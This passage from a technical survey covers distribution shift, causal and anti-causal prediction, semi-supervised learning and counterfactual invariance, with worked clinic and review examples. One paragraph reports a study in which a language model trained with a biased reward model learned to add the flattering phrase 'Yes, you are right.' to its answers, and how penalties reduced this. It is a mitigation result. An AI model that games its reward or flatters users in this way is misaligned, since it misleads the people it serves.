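| accuracy using the true share | 78.3% | 92.6% | 79.1% |

Even rough estimates of the base rate recovered most of the lost accuracy. On an artificial data set whose base rate had not changed, correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%, so the paper recommends testing for a change first.

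In these experiments, the researchers created the shift by leaving out patients from one class, which guarantees that P(X | Y) stays the same. Lipton and colleagues also simulated their shifts, using handwritten digits and small photographs. The results show that the correction works when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds in practice.

Lipton and colleagues estimate the new base rates, then retrain the predictor with one importance weight per label. The clinic would weight ill patients by 0.02 and healthy ones by 1.98. Byrd and Lipton found that such weights lose most of their effect in neural networks trained for a long time, which is a reason to prefer correcting the outputs.

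### When the mechanism changes too

Suppose the clinic uses a more sensitive instrument, which finds the sign in 15% of healthy people instead of 10%. The prevalence is still 1%, but the sign now appears in 15.75% of patients. The clinic solves 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1575 and concludes that 7.2% of its patients are ill. The corrected predictor then gives a patient with the sign a 41% chance of disease, when the true figure is 5.7%.

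With only one sign, the clinic can't detect this mistake, because a higher prevalence would explain the positive rate equally well. A second sign that behaves as it did in training would give an estimate of 1%, and the disagreement with 7.2% would show that something other than prevalence has changed. Lipton and colleagues describe a general version of this check, which reweights the training examples to match the estimated base rates and compares their features with those of the deployment examples. If only the base rates changed, the two sets should match apart from sampling error. The check can still miss a change in P(X | Y) that looks like a change in prevalence, for example if the new instrument affects both signs equally.

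Lipton and colleagues also point out that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly when an unrecorded variable affects both the features and the label, although label shift may still be a good approximation. Several recent papers relax the assumption:

- *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the prevalence to change differently in each age group, as long as the symptoms of an ill or healthy person of a given age stay the same.
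- *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) combines several training sources and allows a fraction of them to be arbitrarily corrupted.
- *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) derives error bounds that help explain why the maximum-likelihood approach behind the EM method tolerates outliers and contaminated data.
- *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a form of shift that covers both covariate and label shift, and extends the EM method to labels of any type.

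Each of these still requires some part of the distribution, or some of the sources, to stay the same. If the prevalence and the mechanism can both change arbitrarily, the clinic's one positive rate has to determine three unknowns: the prevalence, the rate of the sign among the ill and its rate among the healthy.

### Can unlabelled examples improve a predictor?

The clinic learned about its patients from features alone. Schölkopf and colleagues asked when this is possible in general. They considered semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones from the same distribution, and predicted that the unlabelled examples can help in anti-causal prediction but not in causal prediction.

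Predicting illness from a blood test is anti-causal if the illness affects the result. Suppose results are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for healthy people and 4 for ill people, and the two groups are equally large. The best cut-off is 2, which misclassifies 2.3% of people. A modeller who has one labelled result from each group and puts the cut-off halfway between them will typically be off by about 0.7, which raises the error to about 5%. But 10,000 unlabelled results form two clear humps, so the modeller can place the cut-off between them almost exactly and needs the two labels only to tell which hump is which.

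Unlabeled examples can help here because P(X) = Σ_y P(X | y) P(y) depends on P(X | Y) and P(Y), which also determine P(Y | X). Many semi-supervised methods rely on some link between P(X) and P(Y | X). For example, they may assume that examples in the same cluster share a label, or that the boundary between labels runs through a region with few examples.

In causal prediction, where X causes Y, the hypothesis is that P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X). We could learn a lot about P(X) from a survey of how much a million people smoke, but nothing about the risk of lung cancer for someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day.

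Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, prove a Bayesian version of this claim. Let θ be the unknown parameter of the cause's distribution and ψ that of the mechanism. If the prior treats θ and ψ as independent, then after seeing the data

p(θ, ψ | all data) = p(θ | all observed causes) × p(ψ | labelled pairs)

so unlabelled causes have no effect on what we believe about ψ. If the prior treats them as correlated, unlabelled causes can change this belief, but only through the prior. In their example, the effect is the cause plus noise, where θ is the mean of the cause and ψ the mean of the noise. The prior gives both parameters mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.75. An unlimited supply of causes then reveals that θ is 1. Our best guess for ψ moves from 0 to 0.75, although we haven't seen a single effect.

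The proof therefore assumes independence without showing that the assumption is right. In the earlier prescribing example, a correlated prior might be sensible.

In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) point out that unlabelled samples of the causes can reduce a predictor's average loss even if they carry no information about P(Y | X). These samples show which inputs are common, and so where a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, most needs to be accurate.

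The anti-causal direction does not guarantee a benefit either. von Kügelgen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that cluster-based methods can make predictions worse even when the data come from just two normal distributions.

### How fast each kind of data helps

Wu and colleagues worked out how quickly the excess error shrinks, measured by log-loss. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true label. Their analysis uses m labelled training examples and n unlabelled deployment examples. The features take k values in the causal case, and the label takes k′ values in the anti-causal case. Each conditional distribution has one unknown parameter.

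| what differs at deployment | causal prediction | anti-causal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | k/m | (k′ + 1)/(m + n) |
| the distribution of the cause | k/m | 1/n + k′/(m + n) |
| the mechanism | does not shrink to zero | k′/n + 1/(m + n) |
| both | does not shrink to zero | (k′ + 1)/n |

The rates in the causal column do not depend on n, the number of unlabelled examples. With 100 labelled examples, 10,000 unlabelled ones and two possible values, the first row gives 0.02 for causal prediction and 0.0003 for anti-causal prediction. The rates leave out constant factors, so these numbers show only the order of magnitude.

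The second row is covariate shift for causal prediction and label shift for anti-causal prediction. Under label shift, the training data still help estimate how each label produces its features, and only the base rate, a single parameter, has to be estimated from the deployment data.

In the last row, a predictor can adapt without new labels even after everything has changed, but only if the modeller knows the family of distributions in advance and the unlabelled features determine all the parameters. In the clinic with one yes-or-no sign, the features don't determine all the parameters. Even for the blood test, the unlabelled results show two humps but not which one consists of ill people. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only up to swapping the labels, so the modeller needs some outside knowledge, for instance that ill people have higher results.

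### The evidence from 2012

Schölkopf and colleagues tested their hypothesis using results that others had published, rather than new experiments, and sorted the data sets by causal direction.

For the first collection, other researchers had compared 11 semi-supervised methods with two ordinary classifiers on eight benchmark data sets, each with 100 labelled examples. The semi-supervised methods helped on most of the anti-causal or confounded data sets and made no significant difference on the causal one. This is weak evidence because there was only one causal data set. The methods had also seen the test inputs during training, which could help whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features, and most were not extensions of the classifiers they were compared with.

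The second collection avoided both problems. It covered six classifiers, each with and without self-training, on 26 data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). In self-training, a classifier labels the unlabelled examples and then learns from its own labels. Self-training reduced the error on several of the anti-causal or confounded data sets but did not significantly reduce it on any of the three causal ones.

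The third collection covered regression, where the label is a number. Schölkopf and colleagues judged seven of the 31 data sets to be anti-causal and nine to be causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anti-causal data sets (p = 0.0156) and made little difference on most of the causal ones (p = 0.6523).

With seven data sets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value the test can give. If the unlabelled data made no difference, each data set would be equally likely to show a gain or a loss, which gives 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns. The two most extreme are all gains and all losses, and 2/128 = 0.0156. The causal result was far from significant, although the test could have gone as low as 0.0039 with nine data sets. But each test checked for an effect within one group and didn't compare the two groups, and a lack of significance in nine data sets doesn't show that there was no effect.

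Schölkopf and colleagues say that the sorting was also a matter of judgement. They put a classification data set in the anti-causal or confounded group if the label affected even one feature, and counted a data set as causal if they believed the association was mainly due to the features causing the label. They sorted the regression data sets before analysing them, which reduces the risk of bias. The remaining 15 were too unclear to classify.

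### Later tests on language

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues made a larger comparison, using published results on language tasks, in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021). They treated tasks such as summarising and parsing as causal, because the text comes first and a person then writes the summary or marks the grammar. Judging the sentiment of a review is anti-causal, because the reviewer's opinion comes first. Semi-supervised learning improved scores by an average of 0.04 points in 55 causal cases and 1.70 points in 50 anti-causal cases (p = 0.011).

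The causal results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so unlabelled data considerably changed performance on some causal tasks, for better or worse. The two groups also differ in more than causal direction, since many causal tasks require a model to produce a whole text or a grammatical structure, while typical anti-causal tasks require only a single category. Jin and colleagues add that selection bias and the amount of research on each task could have exaggerated the difference between the groups' averages.

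They also tested whether models adapt to new settings more easily in causal tasks, as they should if P(Y | X) is more stable in those tasks. Adaptation improved scores by an average of 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 points in 11 anti-causal cases (p = 0.023).

Jin and colleagues controlled the causal direction in an experiment. They took English sentences, replaced each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and added noise to one of the two versions. The noisy version counts as the effect. They then trained models to translate in both directions, with and without unlabelled text, and scored them by BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct output.

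| noisy version | task | without unlabelled text | gain from unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| cipher | causal (English to cipher) | 19.20 | 1.84 |
| cipher | anti-causal (cipher to English) | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| English | causal (cipher to English) | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| English | anti-causal (English to cipher) | 7.97 | 38.01 |

The anti-causal models had more room to improve, but that can't fully explain their gain, since they ended at about 46 points and the causal models at about 21. The choice of method may also explain some of the gain, because the models used the unlabelled text to practise restoring corrupted sentences, and only the anti-causal task requires removing noise.

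Finally, Jin and colleagues tested the independence assumption. If a cause and its mechanism share no information, then describing the cause first, and then the effect given the cause, should take no more space than the reverse order. They approximated this by measuring how well language and translation models could compress sentences whose original language was known. For text translated from English into Spanish, starting with the original took 2,080 kilobits and starting with the translation took 2,427. Starting with the original was shorter in five of six data sets, all except text translated from French into English. Starting with the English was shorter for English–French translations in both directions, so for that pair the language seems to have mattered more than the causal direction.

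### Predicting from causes and effects together

Doctors usually have both kinds of feature, such as a patient's age and smoking habits (possible causes) and test results (effects). Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that in this case, data from unlabelled patients can help only through P(effects | causes). The distribution of the causes alone doesn't help, because it is independent of the mechanisms for the disease and its effects. For example, suppose blood pressure rises with age, and a disease raises it further. The blood pressures of 40-year-olds may form two humps, one for patients with the disease and one for those without, even if the pressures of all patients together form one broad hump.

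They built a method on this idea. It fits one function from causes to effects for each label, finds the unlabelled patient whom one of the functions fits best, gives that patient the corresponding label and refits. With 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, it reached 65.9% accuracy on a diabetes data set, compared with 62.6% for logistic regression on the labelled patients alone. On a heart disease data set, it reached 71.9%, compared with 52.6%. It was the only method they tried that beat this baseline on all five data sets. But using the causal roles did not guarantee higher accuracy. On heart disease, a standard semi-supervised method that ignored them reached 74.6%, while two of their own methods that assumed a specific form for the distributions reached only 51.8%.

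*Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to features that help cause the label's effects but are neither causes nor effects of the label itself. The pollen count, for example, affects whether someone sneezes but not whether they have a cold. Unlabelled records of pollen and sneezing together can help a classifier predict colds, though unlabelled pollen counts alone can't. Moore and colleagues learn a model of each mechanism, use it to generate extra labelled examples and add these to the classifier's training data. They report better results than the methods they compared it with, on both simulated and real data.

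### Which way does the arrow run?

All of this assumes that we know the causal direction. One could object that classifying handwritten digits, for example, can be causal or anti-causal depending on where the labels came from, and ask whether the theory predicts anything if the same dataset fits both descriptions.

For label shift, it matters whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label, and we can tell which if we know where the labels came from. Suppose the labels in the case-control study came from biopsies. Then the disease caused the sign, and the clinic is right to lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.083. Now suppose a radiologist assigned the labels by looking only at the scans, and judged 90% of people with the sign and 10% of people without it to be ill. The training data would look the same, but the scans would have caused the labels. If the radiologist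 judges scans at the clinic in the same way, 90% of people with the sign will still get the label "ill". The original predictor still predicts these labels correctly, and the correction would make its predictions wrong.

Jin and colleagues find the same difference between two question-answering data sets. For SQuAD, annotators wrote questions about a given passage, so the answer came before the question and finding the answer is anti-causal. For Natural Questions, annotators found answers to existing search queries, which makes the same task causal. Jin and colleagues recommend that data collectors record which came first.

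The data sometimes contain a clue about which variable is the cause. In the parcel example, the scale reading varies over a range of 1 kg whatever the contents weigh, but the contents vary over 0.5 kg when the reading is 0.5 kg and over 1 kg when it is 2 kg. Noise that is simply added to the cause produces the same spread at every value of the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues cite a result that two numerical variables can usually fit this pattern in only one direction. A linear relation with normally distributed noise is an exception that fits both ways.

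The objection is more serious for semi-supervised learning. If annotators label the digits, the image causes the label, so the hypothesis seems to imply that unlabelled images are useless. But images of digits form clusters because writers intended particular digits, and annotators label each cluster with the intended digit. Writers and annotators learned the same ten digits, so the distribution of images and the way people label them are not independent. von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause can create such a dependence, and advise treating the features it affects as informative. Schölkopf and colleagues group confounded data sets with anti-causal ones for the same reason.

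This answer makes the hypothesis harder to test. Whenever unlabelled data help on a task that looks causal, a defender can suggest a hidden common cause. A fair test therefore has to classify the data sets before anyone knows the results, as Schölkopf and colleagues did for regression. The classification should preferably be based on records of how people produced the labels.

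## Where do spurious correlations come from?

A feature can predict a label without causing it for three reasons: the two may share a hidden cause, selection into the data set may link them, or the label may cause the feature through a process that varies between environments. In all three cases the association in the training data is real, so ERM uses it. The association is spurious because it can vanish or reverse even when the causes of the label still affect it in the same way.

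### Common causes, unstable effects and selection

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a common cause in product reviews. People who review books may be more positive than people who review clothing, and book reviews may also get more helpful votes. The graph is tone ← product type → votes. Suppose half the reviews are of books, and that 80% of these are positive and 70% are marked helpful. For clothing, the figures are 40% and 30%, and within each product type the tone makes no difference to the votes. In the pooled data, 57% of positive reviews are marked helpful, compared with 40% of negative ones. In a shop that sells only clothing, the figure would be 30% for both positive and negative reviews.

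This association breaks when the mix of products changes, or when the link between the common cause and the feature changes, for instance if book reviewers become gloomier. If only the tone is recorded, this appears as concept shift, because P(votes | tone) has changed in a way that new base rates can't explain. If the product type is also a feature, the same event is covariate shift, because the probability of a helpful vote given tone and type is still 70% for books and 30% for clothing.

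An effect of the label is a good predictor as long as the process that produces it stays the same. Veitch and colleagues discuss MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs whose labels record whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Sentences written as contradictions contain words like "not" much more often than the others, so negation predicts contradiction. The label causes the negation (label → negation), and annotators with different writing habits would break the association. Even if the base rates of the labels stayed the same, P(X | Y) would change and P(Y | X) would change with it, so this is concept shift. The more sensitive instrument in the previous section, which found a clinical sign in more healthy people, caused the same kind of shift.

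Selection creates spurious correlations through a common effect, as in the example of the car that will not start. Suppose two diseases each independently affect half of a town, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one.

| per 1,000 townspeople | has the second disease | does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| has the first disease | 250, in hospital | 250, in hospital |
| does not have it | 250, in hospital | 250, at home |

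Half of the patients with the first disease have the second, but all of the patients without the first have it, because otherwise they would not be in the hospital. A predictor trained on the hospital's records will therefore predict with certainty that anyone without the first disease has the second. In the town, it will be wrong about half of the people without the first disease. *CausalGame* (2026) credits Berkson (1946) with demonstrating such correlations in hospital populations.

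The association breaks when the admission rule changes or when someone uses the predictor outside the hospital. If the chance of admission depended only on the first disease (the feature), the result would be covariate shift. If it depended only on the second (the label), the result would be label shift. Here it depends on both, and neither correction works. Importance weights leave P(Y | X) unchanged. The base-rate correction from the previous section also fails. In the hospital, the first disease occurs in 50% of patients with the second and 100% of those without it. In the town, it occurs in 50% of people. If π is the estimated share of the town with the second disease, solving 0.5π + (1 − π) = 0.5 gives π = 1, so the modeller would wrongly conclude that everyone in the town has it.

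### Does the route matter to the predictor?

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, produced all three kinds of association in the same collections of text. For the unstable effect, they inserted a marker word that matched the label in 70% of the texts in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. For the common cause, they used a hidden coin toss to influence both the label and the marker. For selection, they kept more of the texts in which a chosen feature agreed with the label. They then reversed each association in the test data. The classifier was a fixed language model (DistilBERT) with one trainable layer on top. The table gives its accuracy, after ordinary training, first on data like the training data and then on the reversed data.

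| source of the association | helpful book reviews | news topics | thriller or romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstable effect of the label | 81% → 12% | 81% → 42% | 81% → 15% |
| common cause | 87% → 50% | 86% → 24% | 74% → 62% |
| selection | 84% → 54% | 93% → 76% | 79% → 21% |

Guessing would give 25% on the four news topics and 50% on the other tasks. Models trained in the ordinary way therefore relied on associations of every origin, though the rows don't allow a fair comparison of the three origins because the associations differed in strength. A complete reversal is also more severe than most changes outside a laboratory. Grunenwald and colleagues got a similar result with an existing association between gender and profession in online biographies. They strengthened it by resampling, and when they reversed it, accuracy averaged 43% over ten pairs of professions.

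The source of a spurious correlation matters to someone who wants to fix the problem, but it can be hard to identify. In *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026) note that it is generally impossible to tell a hidden common cause from selection using a single observational data set. They show that it is possible with data from several environments. Suppose age affects blood pressure, and so does diet, which nobody recorded. If diets change, the blood pressure of people of a given age changes, but the ages in the data don't. Suppose instead that a clinic keeps records only of people whose blood pressure exceeds some threshold. If it raises the threshold, both the blood pressures and the ages in its records change. A change in a selection rule affects everything upstream of the selection, while a change in a hidden common cause affects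 only the variables it acts on. The method assumes that mechanisms change rarely and independently of one another, and requires the causal graph of the recorded variables or an estimate of it.

### Defining what a predictor should ignore

Veitch and colleagues began with stress tests, in which a tester changes something irrelevant in the input and checks whether the prediction changes. Replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in "tasty Mexican food" shouldn't alter a model's estimate of how much the writer enjoyed the meal. Call the irrelevant factor Z, the nuisance variable, and write X(z) for the input we would have seen if Z had been z, leaving all else fixed. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives the same answer whichever value Z takes:

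f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with probability 1. This is a requirement on every single case and not on averages.

The theory divides the input into three parts. Take Z to be the tone of a review and Y to be whether readers find it helpful:

- X⊥Z is the part that Z does not affect, such as the reviewer's remarks about sizing.
- X⊥Y is the part with no causal link to Y, such as a stray "wonderful" that makes no difference to voters.
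- X_Y∧Z is the part that Z affects and that also has a causal link to Y. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful.

Nobody has to locate these parts in the text. Veitch and colleagues prove that X⊥Z exists whenever Z is discrete, and that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on X⊥Z alone. They call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if the rest of the input adds no information about Y once Z and X⊥Z are known. The association in the reviews is not purely spurious if enthusiasm leads reviewers to include useful detail. Whether a predictor should use that detail then depends on the application.

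### Two graphs, two signatures

We can't check counterfactual invariance directly, because each review exists in only one version. But it has consequences that we can check in ordinary data if we have recorded Z or a stand-in for it.

In the anti-causal graph, the label causes X⊥Z, and a common cause or selection links the label to Z. Predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review is an example, with the film's genre as Z. Any association between X⊥Z and Z has to run through Y, so it disappears among examples with the same label. A counterfactually invariant predictor therefore satisfies

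f(X) is independent of Z given Y

In the causal graph with a common cause U, the arrows are X⊥Z → Y ← U → Z. The label is now a common effect of X⊥Z and U. These two are independent in the data as a whole but become dependent among examples with the same label. The signature is therefore

f(X) is independent of Z

If selection rather than a common cause links Y and Z in the causal graph, and the association is purely spurious, the predictor should again be independent of Z given Y. In fairness research, where Z is a protected attribute such as race, independence from Z is called demographic parity and independence from Z given Y is called equalised odds. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) work out which causal graphs lead to which condition.

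Veitch and colleagues enforce a signature by adding a penalty to the training loss. The marginal penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1. The conditional penalty measures the same distance separately within each label.

### Enforcing the wrong signature

Suppose half of all film reviews are favourable, and reviews of comedies make up 80% of the favourable reviews and 20% of the others. A model that classified every review correctly would call 80% of comedy reviews favourable and 20% of the rest. It would still incur the marginal penalty, even though it ignores genre. To avoid the penalty, a model must give favourable predictions equally often in both groups, which limits its accuracy to 70%. Reaching 70% requires using the genre, for example by applying a stricter standard to comedy reviews. If a model ignores genre and still avoids the penalty,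 its predictions can't depend on whether the review is favourable, so its accuracy is 50%.

The opposite mistake is just as harmful. Suppose readers mark a review as helpful if it is detailed or if it is about a book. Half the reviews are detailed, half are about books, and the two properties are independent. A review's tone is positive exactly when it is about a book. A prediction based on detail alone is then independent of tone. But among the reviews marked helpful, half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones are detailed, by the same arithmetic as in the hospital example. The conditional penalty would therefore penalize this predictor too, and a predictor that uses only detail can avoid the penalty only by predicting the same thing for every review.

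Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is right for every route to a spurious correlation. They also tested this on photographs of toys, in which the lighting was an unstable effect of the toy's category. Ordinary training reached 65.5% accuracy on an unseen environment. Adding a penalty to enforce the correct condition raised this to 85.4%, and penalties for three incorrect conditions raised it to between 72.7% and 79.7%. In this test, an incorrect penalty helped only at a well-chosen strength, and accuracy fell below 40% as its weight grew. The environments contained different toys, so the correct condition required independence given both the label and the environment. Leaving out the environment lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points.

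Some modellers try to remove the association before training by resampling the data until Y and Z are independent. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, found that this works well in a simple anti-causal task. They trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones in images with a coloured strip that was associated with the label. Without balancing, accuracy was 93.7% on similar data but 71.7% on data without the association. With balancing, it was 88.0%. In the causal graph, however, balancing makes X⊥Z and Z dependent overall, because they are dependent within each label and resampling changes the mix of labels at each value of Z. A marginal penalty applied after balancing therefore removes useful information. On reviews, models trained with both balancing and the penalty were less accurate than models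 trained on the original data with a similar penalty.

### When a good predictor stays good

Passing stress tests is of little use if the predictor is inaccurate at deployment. Veitch and colleagues therefore ask when the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best one at deployment. They compare distributions that share a causal graph and have the same P(Y), and that differ only in the distribution of the common cause or in the selection rule. For squared error or cross-entropy loss, the best invariant predictor is the same in both if one of these conditions holds:

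- The graph is anti-causal.
- The graph is causal, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from selection without a common cause.
- The graph is causal, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from a common cause without selection. X⊥Z and the common cause must also have additive effects, so that Y = g(X⊥Z) + h(U) + noise.

The proof for the anti-causal graph is short. The best invariant predictor estimates

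P(Y | X⊥Z) = P(X⊥Z | Y) P(Y) / Σ_y P(X⊥Z | y) P(y)

Changing the common cause or the selection rule doesn't affect P(X⊥Z | Y), because neither is connected to X⊥Z once Y is given. P(Y) is the same by assumption, so the whole expression stays the same. The result fails if P(Y) changes, as it did for the clinic, even though the clinic's predictor used no shortcut. Counterfactual invariance therefore doesn't protect against label shift, although a modeller who knew the new base rate could apply the earlier correction to an invariant predictor's outputs.

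The effects must be additive. Suppose, for example, that readers want long reviews of books and short reviews of clothing, and that half of all reviews are long whatever the product. If book reviews fall from 90% of the total to 10%, readers still find half of all reviews helpful, so P(Y) hasn't changed. But the probability that a long review is helpful falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Length has nothing to do with tone, but a predictor that relies on length is still wrong most of the time after the change.

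The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another. If the association is purely spurious, and each value of Z occurs with more than one label, the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss of any predictor. Otherwise it may have to ignore useful information. Veitch and colleagues' example is an input that equals 1 when Y and Z are both 1, and 0 otherwise. An input of 1 guarantees that Y is 1 in every environment. But setting Z to 0 would change that input to 0, so an invariant predictor has to give the same answer for both inputs.

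### The tests on text

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory in 2021 on BERT, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment, they tossed a coin for each review to choose which of two meaningless endings to add to the words "the" and "and". The label was the star rating, which makes the task anti-causal, and they resampled the reviews so that the coin and the label agreed only 30% of the time. They then swapped the endings and counted how often the predicted label changed. With the conditional penalty, which matches the task's causal graph, the prediction changed in 1.4% of cases. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties also lowered accuracy.

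Another experiment used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment, the nuisance variable. In the causal task, the label was whether readers found the review helpful. In the anti-causal task, it was whether the product belonged to the category "Clothing". Sentiment and label again agreed in 30% of training examples. A rule that predicted the opposite of the sentiment would have been right 70% of the time in training, but only 20% of the time in a test set where the two agreed in 80% of cases. On that test set, the unpenalised model for helpfulness did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty kept more of their accuracy across the test sets, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. The anti-causal model was more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives with the marginal penalty than with no penalty. This may be because, as in the film example,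 a model can satisfy the wrong condition by using the nuisance variable to offset its own predictions.

On the MNLI sentence pairs, grouped by label and by whether they contained a negation word, the conditional penalty considerably improved accuracy in the worst group, but the marginal penalty did not. These tests support the theory's main practical claim, but the experimenters knew what Z was, and in every test except MNLI they had created or adjusted the association themselves.

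In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied both penalties to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training according to human preferences. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained Llama 3 8B with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The marginal penalty lowered this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%. The conditional penalty is the right one here because they added the phrase according to which answer was preferred, which made it an effect of the label. Their causal diagram, however, implies the marginal penalty.

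Their results on film reviews were less clear-cut. They filtered the data so that all positive reviews mentioned a particular topic, which is a form of selection. The conditional penalty reduced the resulting bias most, but accuracy was only about 60%, compared with about 88% for the marginal penalty. Choosing the penalty from the graph evidently does not guarantee an accurate model.

### Why passing the test is not enough

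A counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy the right signature, but a predictor can satisfy it and still rely on Z in every case. Suppose half the reviews are long and half are short, and a coin toss decides which of two meaningless endings each review gets. A model predicts "helpful" for long reviews with one ending and short reviews with the other. It predicts "helpful" half the time for either ending, so its predictions are independent of the ending, yet swapping the endings would reverse every prediction. The signature misses this because it only concerns the distribution of predictions across reviews, and counterfactual invariance requires the prediction for each review to stay the same when its ending changes. An unrecorded common cause of Z and X, or values of Z missing from the training data, can also hide the influence of Z.

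Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the same arithmetic to prove the stronger result that no set of independence conditions limits how often a yes-or-no prediction would change if Z changed. They also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is counterfactually invariant only if it uses nothing that Z affects. If Z affects every feature, only constant predictions qualify. "Almost all" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if the model's parameters were picked at random. Penalised training doesn't pick predictors at random, and in Veitch and colleagues' experiments a lower penalty usually went with fewer changed predictions. But because independence conditions can't guarantee this, a modeller who wants to know how a predictor responds to Z has to change Z and measure how the predictions change.

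The opposite risk is that the penalty removes more information than it should. Veitch and colleagues warn that this will happen if X⊥Z and Z have a common cause of their own, since the signatures are based on the assumption that they don't.

### When the shortcut is a cause of the label

So far Z has had no effect on Y except perhaps through the input, but in medicine the variable that looks like a shortcut is often a cause of the disease. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. A high body mass index (BMI) can cause it, and both BMI and the disease affect the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG). If a new population has a higher BMI, it also has more of the disease. P(Y) changes, so Veitch and colleagues' theorem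 doesn't apply.

Suppose the disease affects 30% of people with a high BMI and 5% of the rest. A sign on the ECG appears in 90% of people with the disease, 30% of healthy people with a high BMI and 10% of other healthy people. The share of people with a high BMI is 20% in the training data and 60% at deployment.

| | training | deployment |
|---|---|---|
| prevalence of the disease | 0.10 | 0.20 |
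| probability of disease given the sign | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| the same, for people with a high BMI | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| the same, for everyone else | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The last two rows don't change. If V is BMI, P(Y | X, V) is stable for the same reason as in the earlier example of smoking as a risk factor. The remedy is therefore to include BMI among the predictor's features, which makes the change in prevalence ordinary covariate shift. A predictor that ignored BMI would still be exposed to that change.

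The difference can be much larger than in the table. In one of Blaas and colleagues' simulations, a high reading indicated disease in one group and a low reading indicated it in the other. A predictor that wasn't given the group did worse than random guessing once the second group had grown from 40% of the population to more than 80%. A predictor that was given the group did as well as the best possible predictor throughout. Blaas and colleagues also used about 21,800 real ECG recordings, with the patient's age as V, and raised the share of patients over 74 in the test set from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age to the model brought only slight and inconsistent gains there, but did no harm.

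Adding V can do harm if its association with Y is spurious, because the predictor will then rely on an association that changes between settings. Blaas and colleagues suggest comparing P(Y | V) in training and deployment, if some labelled deployment data are available. If people of the same age have the disease equally often in both settings, age belongs in the model. This had to be true in their test, because they changed only how many patients of each age they sampled. It might not be true of two real hospitals, and without labelled data the modeller has to rely on medical knowledge to decide whether to include age.

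## Which features stay reliable, and when is it worth using the others?

The direct causes of a label Y are its most dependable predictors. If a modeller has recorded all of them, and nothing interferes with the mechanism that turns them into Y, P(Y | direct causes) stays the same under any intervention on the other variables. A predictor that uses only these causes has the lowest worst-case error when the other variables can change without limit, but when those variables change only moderately, it is often less accurate than a predictor trained on all the variables by empirical risk minimization (ERM).

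### Why direct causes are stable

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a short proof. In a structural causal model, the label has its own equation,

Y := g(direct causes, U)

where the noise U is independent of the causes. An intervention on another variable leaves this equation as it was. Among cases in which the causes have the value x, Y is therefore distributed as g(x, U) both before and after the intervention. The value x may become more or less common, but that is only covariate shift.

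Each condition matters. The causes have to be direct ones. Suppose smoking leads to lung cancer only through tar in the lungs. If new filters let less tar through, the risk for someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day falls, but the risk at a given level of tar does not. The modeller also needs all the direct causes, or at least those that are related to the recorded ones or whose distribution may change. If C stands for the recorded causes and H for a missing one,

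P(Y | C) = Σ_h P(Y | C, h) P(h | C)

and the last factor can differ between environments even if the mechanism for Y does not. Finally, nothing may act on Y itself. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, its causes no longer predict the diagnosis in the same way.

### What stability costs

Here is a small example with one cause and one effect of the label:

X₁ := noise, Y := X₁ + U, X₂ := kY + N

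All three noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ could be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness and X₂ a laboratory reading, with k depending on how the laboratory works. In training, k = 1.

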